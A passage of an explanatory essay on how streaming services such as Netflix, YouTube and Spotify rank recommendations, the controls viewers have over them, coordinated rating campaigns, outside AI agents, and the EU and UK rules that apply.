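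Outsiders learn little from published ranking criteria without the weights. In the earlier comparison of two titles, the order reversed once a thumbs-up counted for more than about 1.43 extra hours of viewing. In either case, a service could truthfully say that it considers viewing time and ratings. Netflix could also change the weights every few weeks, as it did in early 2025, without revising such a statement. Outsiders would learn more if services published the exact weights, but studios could then exploit them, for example by stretching a six-part story to ten parts if viewing hours counted heavily.

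### Ratings, hidden titles and new profiles

Ratings give a service some evidence of whether people valued what they watched, but they affect recommendations only if the service gives them enough weight. An instruction to hide a title has a more direct effect, because the service can remove the title after ranking the page.

The Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from more than 22,000 volunteers to compare these kinds of control on YouTube. It measured the share of unwanted recommendations each control prevented, compared with a group whose button presses never reached YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%, removing a video from the viewing history 29%, the dislike button 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Instructions to exclude something worked better than opinions, but even the most effective control prevented less than half of unwanted recommendations.

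Hiding titles gives a viewer limited protection against commercial steering. She can hide an original that Netflix keeps showing her, but Netflix will be showing her another one next month.

Starting a new profile removes the effect of a viewer's old tastes and other people's viewing, but it also removes most of the evidence about what she likes, which could make her easier to steer. Suppose a licensed film would suit her 4 points better than an original with the same average appeal. A service with a long record of her viewing might discount that difference by a fifth, leaving the film 3.2 points ahead. On a new profile, it might discount the difference by nine-tenths, leaving the film only 0.4 points ahead. A commercial bonus of half a point for the original would then put it first on the new profile but not on the old one.

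### Switching off personalisation

Without personalisation, a service can't learn that a particular viewer struggles to stop watching late at night. But its recommendations would suit people less well, and showing everyone the same list of hits would narrow what they watch, as in the simulation by Zielnicki and colleagues.

Without personalization, a service could still fill a page with its own productions for commercial reasons, but this would be easier to detect. If everyone in a country saw the same page, a journalist could record it each day and count the originals without having to consider whether they suited one subscriber's taste.

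The alternative to personalized recommendations can be unattractive. Since August 2023, YouTube has shown a nearly empty homepage to people who have switched off their viewing history and have little past activity. They avoid recommendations based on their history but lose most of the page's usefulness.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the European Commission's consultation on new consumer law raised the less drastic option of letting people choose the criteria for their recommendations. A viewer could, for instance, ask Netflix to rank titles by how often similar people finished them and gave them a thumbs-up. That would address the gap between what people watch and what they are glad to have watched, provided that the service followed the viewer's choice and did not also favor titles for commercial reasons.

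### Stating a wish to AI Discover

On 3 November 2026, Netflix introduced AI Discover, a tab in its TV app that it is testing with a small group of American subscribers. According to Cobb (2026), in *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App*, viewers pick a theme, such as Scare Me or Quick Watches, after seeing a clip from a film or series that fits it. Netflix then recommends titles and offers narrower themes. Viewers can ask for Something Different, or use a button beside each title to keep it or tell Netflix not to suggest it again.

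The main benefit of letting viewers say what they want is likely to be better predictions. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said in June that people want to know "what's right for me in this moment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Aims to Use AI to Help Viewers Manage Content Overload* (2026). A viewing history can't show that someone has had a bad day and wants a comedy. Viewers also make a request before the first episode can hook them. If a viewer picks Quick Watches at ten o'clock because she wants to be asleep by eleven, Netflix has evidence of what she wants on reflection, though it could still play another episode afterwards.

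A viewer's request limits the platform's steering more when few titles fit it. Suppose the best licensed match is worth 9 to the viewer, and each original that fits is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 9. If the platform adds a commercial bonus of 0.5 to its originals, an original ranks first when at least one is worth more than 8.5, which is more likely when more originals fit the request.

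| Request | Originals that fit | Chance that an original comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Something light | 40 | 90% |
| A courtroom drama in French, under 100 minutes | 2 | 11% |

So far, AI Discover leans towards vague requests, although other themes listed by Moss (2026) in *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch* are more specific, such as Family Scandal Sagas and Royal Court Intrigue. But Netflix writes the themes and decides which to offer. WebWire's *Netflix launches AI-powered discovery trial* notes that some may reflect what is new or popular, which again tends to help recent originals. A service with an expensive period drama to promote could offer a theme that suits it and use the drama for the preview clip. Because the viewer would feel that she had chosen the subject herself, she might be less likely to suspect promotion than if the drama had appeared on the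 billboard.

A Netflix spokesperson described a more open control in The A.V. Club's *Netflix's new AI wants to really, really know you* (2026): "Tell us what you're after, and the experience adjusts." If viewers could ask for anything in their own words, specific requests could make it harder for Netflix to steer them. Researchers could also send the same request from many profiles and check whether Netflix originals came up more often than equally suitable licensed titles. They would have to account for each profile's viewing history, which AI Discover also uses.

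*Netflix tests AI-powered content discovery on smart TVs* (Keys, 2026) reports that engagement and feedback will help Netflix decide which of the tools it is testing to keep. *Variety*, quoted in Slashdot's *Netflix Launches First AI-Branded Content Recommendations Feature on TVs* (2026), says the hope is to increase total watch time. A tool might do badly by that measure if viewers used it to find one good film and then stopped watching. Netflix has also said that it will remember feedback within AI Discover, which leaves open whether a title a viewer rejects there can still appear on their homepage.

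### Agents from outside the service

A viewer could instead ask an AI agent from another company to choose for her. The agent would have no reason to favor Netflix's own series, and it could recommend something on a rival service. It could also ask her the next day what she was glad to have watched, and base its recommendations on her answers rather than on viewing hours. Its predictions might be worse, because it would lack Netflix's records of millions of other viewers. European subscribers can at least request their own viewing records and give them to an agent.

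The agent would also need an up-to-date list of what each service offers. In 2014, Netflix closed the public programming interface that had let outside software use its catalogue data. Independent databases exist, but *Close Contact for Context* (Iordache, García Leiva and Raats, 2025) found that several of them listed titles missing from the services' catalogues.

Gamba and colleagues compare AI agents with ad blockers, which also promised to act for the user. Ad blockers depended on what web browsers allowed extensions to do. In 2019, Google announced that extensions for its Chrome browser would have to declare their filtering rules in advance instead of examining each request as it happened. Google cited security and speed and did not ban any ad blocker, but the change made ad blockers less capable. Firefox kept the older method. A streaming service has even more control over its television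 app, where a viewer can't install an extension that reorders the rows.

Outside agents may also come to rank titles partly by what earns them money. In 2011, the company behind Adblock Plus began letting through adverts that met its standards, and it charged larger advertisers for this. An agent that recommends films for free could similarly take a commission from the service that shows them. The viewer would then have to trust a second company whose ranking she couldn't inspect.

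Gamba and colleagues are also concerned about who sets the technical standards for connecting agents to other software. Anthropic released the most widely adopted standard, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation. Technology providers make up the foundation's governing board, and users' organisations have no formal place on it. Gamba and colleagues argue that the foundation's choices can still be challenged, because companies have not yet built much that depends on them.

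### Viewers who coordinate their ratings

Some people try to change other people's recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports that 32 of 100 people surveyed said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what others saw.

The same paper models when this works. A recommender that has seen too few ratings keeps only the strongest patterns in them and discards the rest as noise. For a group of people who rate things identically, the strength of a pattern is

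**strength = √(sum of their squared ratings)**

Suppose 100 mainstream viewers each give four popular films a rating of 1, and nine fans give only one niche film a 1. The mainstream pattern has a strength of √400, or 20, and the fans' pattern has a strength of √9, or 3. If the recommender discards patterns with a strength below 4, it loses the fans' pattern and shows them popular films.

If 16 of the mainstream viewers help by giving the niche film 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.4, so the recommender keeps it and starts showing the niche film to its fans. The helpers still get popular films, because they rate those higher. If they gave the niche film more than 1, it would become their own top recommendation. Fedorova and colleagues show that a campaign has to find a rating high enough for the recommender to keep the pattern but low enough to leave the helpers' own recommendations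 unchanged, which real users would struggle to do without information about the system.

They also tested the idea with a language model that recommended young-adult books from Goodreads data. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also added books by ten less popular authors to their shelves. Recommendations for those authors' natural readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. Recruiting such a large share of mainstream readers would be hard, but much smaller groups may be enough on music services. In a simulation that Fedorova and colleagues cite, Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner found that fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could greatly increase recommendations of a song by choosing where to place it in their playlists.

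Coordinated rating addresses popularity bias but has no effect on any weight the service gives to its commercial interests. It can benefit the company, because participants use the service more than they otherwise would. A record label with thousands of fake accounts can use the same method, so a service has good reason to be suspicious of sudden enthusiasm for an obscure song.

### The Digital Services Act

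European law covers several of these remedies, but much of it applies to platforms like YouTube and not to a service that picks its own catalogue. In December 2026, the main rules were:

| Rule | What it requires | Netflix's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platforms must explain their main ranking criteria | Probably outside |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms must offer an option without profiling | Probably outside |
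| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders must disclose payment for a higher place in search results | Inside only for paid search results |
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive | Services must offer European works and make them prominent | Inside |
| UK Media Act 2024 | Television platforms must give public-service apps prominence | Outside |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Traders must not use manipulative interfaces | Inside, if it becomes law |

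Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires an online platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions. The platform must give the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options people have to change the parameters. The article does not require a platform to publish numerical weights or explain each recommendation.

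Article 38 also requires platforms to offer at least one version of the recommender that does not use profiling. It applies only to very large online platforms, while Article 27 applies to all online platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Commission designates platforms as very large when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information its users provide and makes it public at their request. YouTube fits because people upload their own videos, and the Commission designated it as very large in 2023. Netflix chooses and licenses the films it shows, so it appears to fall outside the definition, whatever its size. Spotify is harder to classify because it licenses music from labels but also lets almost anyone publish a podcast. The rules may apply to its podcast recommendations but not to most of its music recommendations.

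A separate law, the Digital Markets Act, bans companies from favouring their own products and services in rankings. But it applies only to companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only to certain kinds of service, such as search engines and video-sharing platforms. Subscription catalogues are not among those services, so no EU rule specifically forbids Netflix from ranking its originals above licensed titles.

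### Paid ranking and the Digital Fairness Act

Since 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required businesses of every kind to clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking in search results. Payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission. Spotify's Discovery Mode, which critics compare to payola, involves something similar, since labels accept a lower royalty. But the rule covers results "in response to a consumer's online search query", and most of Spotify's recommendations appear without one. A court would also have to accept that a song within a subscription counts as a product.

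Tools like AI Discover make this distinction less clear. If a viewer asks for a funny film under two hours, the list she gets looks much like search results. If a studio paid to appear near the top, its film might then need a label that it could avoid on the homepage. The rule would still not cover Netflix's promotion of its own series, because nobody pays for that.

The directive's general ban on misleading people is broader, but it applies only when a practice is likely to affect a transactional decision, such as buying or cancelling. A viewer who picks a series from a misleading row has already paid for her subscription, so her choice may not count. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft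 counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Under that definition, a regulator could argue that a page was unfair because it misled the viewer into watching for longer.

The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles a ban in the Digital Services Act but would apply to every business with an online interface, and so to Netflix. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be about $2.7 billion based on Netflix's 2025 revenue. It is less clear whether giving commercial interests a small weight in a ranking would count as manipulation through an interface, since the viewer sees an ordinary row of titles.

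Other provisions address regretted viewing and would require services to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, or that a company could reasonably foresee would encourage it, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the Commission's recent KIDS Act proposal would be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions.

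Autoplay is an obvious candidate, but Netflix already lets people turn it off, though not everyone knows this. If only one subscriber in ten turned it off, and each watched 21 fewer minutes a day, as in the autoplay experiment, average viewing would fall by about two minutes a day. A rule that made "off" the default would probably reduce viewing far more. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but similarly thinks that, as a whole, it leaves too much of the work to users.

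None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions and may change the text. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the law entered into force.

### Rules that require steering

Some laws tell services to promote certain titles for public reasons. In the formula for ranking titles, they add another term:

**score = predicted value to the viewer + *w* × commercial value + *p* × public value**

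The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires video services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to display those works prominently. The rule is meant to support European film and television, including work in languages with small audiences. A viewer who would have preferred an American thriller may be served slightly less well, as she is when a service promotes its own productions, but the rule is public and legislators can change it.

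Requiring a share of the catalogue to be European does little to guarantee that viewers see those titles. Iordache and colleagues counted 7,136 titles on Netflix in Belgium in October 2023. A 30% quota would require about 2,140 European titles, and Netflix could place nearly all of them where nobody looks. The researchers also found nine short European films that Disney+ had added on a single day and that never appeared on its pages during the study. Services often buy such titles cheaply in packages to meet the quota.

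The duty to give European works prominence is meant to prevent this, but national regulators interpret it differently. Some expect a dedicated homepage section or banners, and others do not. Iordache and colleagues examined Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and Apple TV+ in Spain and Belgium, using new accounts on which they watched nothing. Among the European titles they tracked, only originals and exclusives reached the large banner at the top of the page. One of the most prominent European works on Disney+ was *The Kardashians*, which counted as European because it was a US-British co-production.

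A service can therefore meet its duty to feature European works and promote its own productions at the same time. If a Spanish original and an independent Spanish film both count as European, Netflix has no legal reason to put the independent film on the billboard. A rule that reserved some prominent places for independent European works would separate the two aims, but it would make recommendations worse for viewers if those works suited them less well than the titles they replaced.

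The UK's Media Act 2024 covers the software on smart televisions and streaming devices, and requires the platforms that ministers designate to give public-service apps such as BBC iPlayer appropriate prominence. It doesn't require Netflix to recommend BBC programmes, but a company such as Amazon, which makes streaming devices and runs Prime Video, could have to give a competitor's app a good position on its home screen.
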